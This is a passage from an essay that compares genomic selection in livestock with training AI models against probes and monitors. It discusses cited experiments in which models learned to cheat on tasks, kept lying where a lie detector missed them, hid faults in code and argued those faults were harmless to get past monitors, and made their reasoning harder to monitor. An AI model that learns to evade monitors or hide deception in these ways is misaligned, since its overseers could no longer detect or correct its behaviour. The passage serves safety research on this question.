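In MacDermott's example this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Suppose that training on the test made it useless, because every model passed, but also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A model that passed would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, instead of 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if training shapes a model's values early, before it is capable enough to fake the test. The arithmetic is correct, but neither essay has data on how much training on a real test would change the share of aligned models or the test's ability to tell them from misaligned ones.

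Breeding is less independent than MacDermott's procedure. A breeder rejects calves by their scores but then breeds from those that pass, so the next generation inherits whatever the prediction got wrong. The table compares the two with other uses of an internal signal:

| Method | Where new candidates come from | Can a gradient act directly on what the predictor reads? | Does each round build on the last? |
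|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic selection | Mutation and recombination | No | Yes |
| Choosing among separately trained models | New training runs | No | No, if the runs are independent |
| Filtering a fixed data set | Existing examples | No | No |
| Using a probe score as a reward | The model in training | No | Yes |
| Training through the probe | The model in training | Yes | Yes |

### Filtered data, held-out probes and refitting

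Filtering avoids the gradient problem, but unwanted behavior can still get through. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, cites an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues let one model learn to cheat on its tasks, removed the examples of cheating from its output, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still cheated. The essay suggests that the remaining text may have carried traits that a filter can't detect. This loosely resembles hitchhiking in livestock, where unwanted variants spread because they sit near the ones breeders select.

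Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a use of a lie detector that falls between filtering and reward. The detector read the original model's activations and influenced only the labels on the data used to train a reward model. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers after training in a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% in one with 405 billion. Larger reward models learned to favour undetected lies more strongly in some settings, but the larger language models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset this. They ran few experiments at the largest size, so the trend is less certain there.

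They also fitted new probes to the trained models' activations, and the measured rates hardly changed. This is evidence that using a detector for labelling need not make a model unreadable, but it is weaker evidence about training with a gradient through the probe.

Refitting is safer in cattle because it doesn't change how DNA stores information. The gene stays where it is even if evaluators assign its effect to a different marker, so they can find it again. When developers repeatedly train a model through a probe and refit the probe, each new probe uses information that was still readable, and further training may hide that too. Training through a frozen probe puts pressure on only one way of reading the information and may leave others intact, but the probe becomes outdated as the model changes. Developers could avoid both problems by refitting a probe for monitoring and keeping it out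 of the loss.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes recalculating the probe at every step and letting the gradient pass through that calculation too. Training would then account for how the probe follows the information when it moves. The commenter admits that a model could still store the information in a form no simple probe can read.

Combining different checks may also help. The April essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide faults in code. The model learned to write subtler faults when trained against a monitor that read only the code, and to argue that the faults were harmless when the monitor also read its reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to hide faults better without alerting the monitor that read that reasoning. These monitors read text, so the result may not carry over to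 probes.

### The case for encouragement

Breeders roughly doubled genetic gain in US Holsteins using predictions less accurate than progeny tests, and without knowing most of the genes involved. They made especially large relative gains in fertility and longevity, which are hard to judge from an animal's own performance. Nanda hopes for something similar in AI, where it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model acted well for the right reasons. Genomic selection and training on internal signals also save money on checking. Prasad and colleagues spent about a hundredth of what it would have cost to grade the answers with a larger model.

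The precedent supports statistical prediction more than the search for mechanisms. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* calls genomic selection the "crowning achievement" of the statistical approach, which doesn't require identifying the causal variants. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes the more ambitious goal of splitting an AI model into parts with known meanings, predicting what each training example will teach it, and changing what the model learns where necessary. Breeders succeeded without comparable knowledge because they only chose which animals to breed. Developers who intervene in a model's activations have more need to know which ones cause its behaviour.

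Breeders also had reliable outcomes to learn from. *From linear models to deep learning*, a recent review, identifies the quality and quantity of performance records as crucial to the method's success. Developers can often check whether a factual claim is true, so this part of the precedent applies well to Prasad's work. But they have no record of a model's hidden intentions comparable to the milk records of a bull's daughters. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied only lies that a reader could recognise from the conversation itself.

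### The case for caution

Genomic predictions misled cattle breeders even though cattle can't adapt to the genotyping chip and the breeders had decades of records. Evaluators misread fertility for years despite having more than 100 million records. Pedigree evaluations underrated DNA-selected bulls, and a harmful haplotype spread through one popular sire before anyone knew about it. Developers who train AI models on probes face the same statistical problems, as well as evasion by the models, and may have fewer independent records with which to notice them.

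Traits outside the selection target are a particular concern. *Methods to detect selection history in a population under ongoing directional selection* examines ways to detect past selection on such traits from marker frequencies and estimated marker effects. A developer could similarly compare a model's properties before and after training, focusing on those that no reward covered.

In both fields, the risk depends on whether the goals conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues found that rewarding a model's written reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor if the reward conflicted with the one for the final answer, but not if the two rewards were unrelated. In livestock, a negative genetic correlation between two traits creates a similar conflict.

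The cattle record also weakens this warning somewhat, because several of the problems began before genomic selection, and breeders noticed many of them and repaired some. They were able to do so partly because cattle take more than two years per generation. An AI training run can finish long before anyone has collected comparable evidence.

### The case that the precedent does not transfer

Genomic selection works with variation that arises by chance and with DNA that the predictor can't influence. Training through a probe has neither safeguard, so the breeders' success is weak evidence that such training would be safe. Some of the harms seen in livestock don't transfer to AI, because a single model has no close relatives to mate with and no second chromosome copy to mask a lethal gene. Nanda argues that researchers should settle the open questions about probes by experiment. They can run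 such experiments in weeks, whereas breeders have to wait for cattle to mature.

This objection is much weaker when developers use a probe only to select answers. If a model writes 32 independent answers to a question and their quality is normally distributed, the answer with the highest probe score will score about 2.07 standard deviations above average. With a probe accuracy of 0.5, its expected quality is 2.07 × 0.5, or about 1.0 standard deviation above average. A breeder choosing the highest-scoring of 32 unrelated calves at the same accuracy would expect the same gain.
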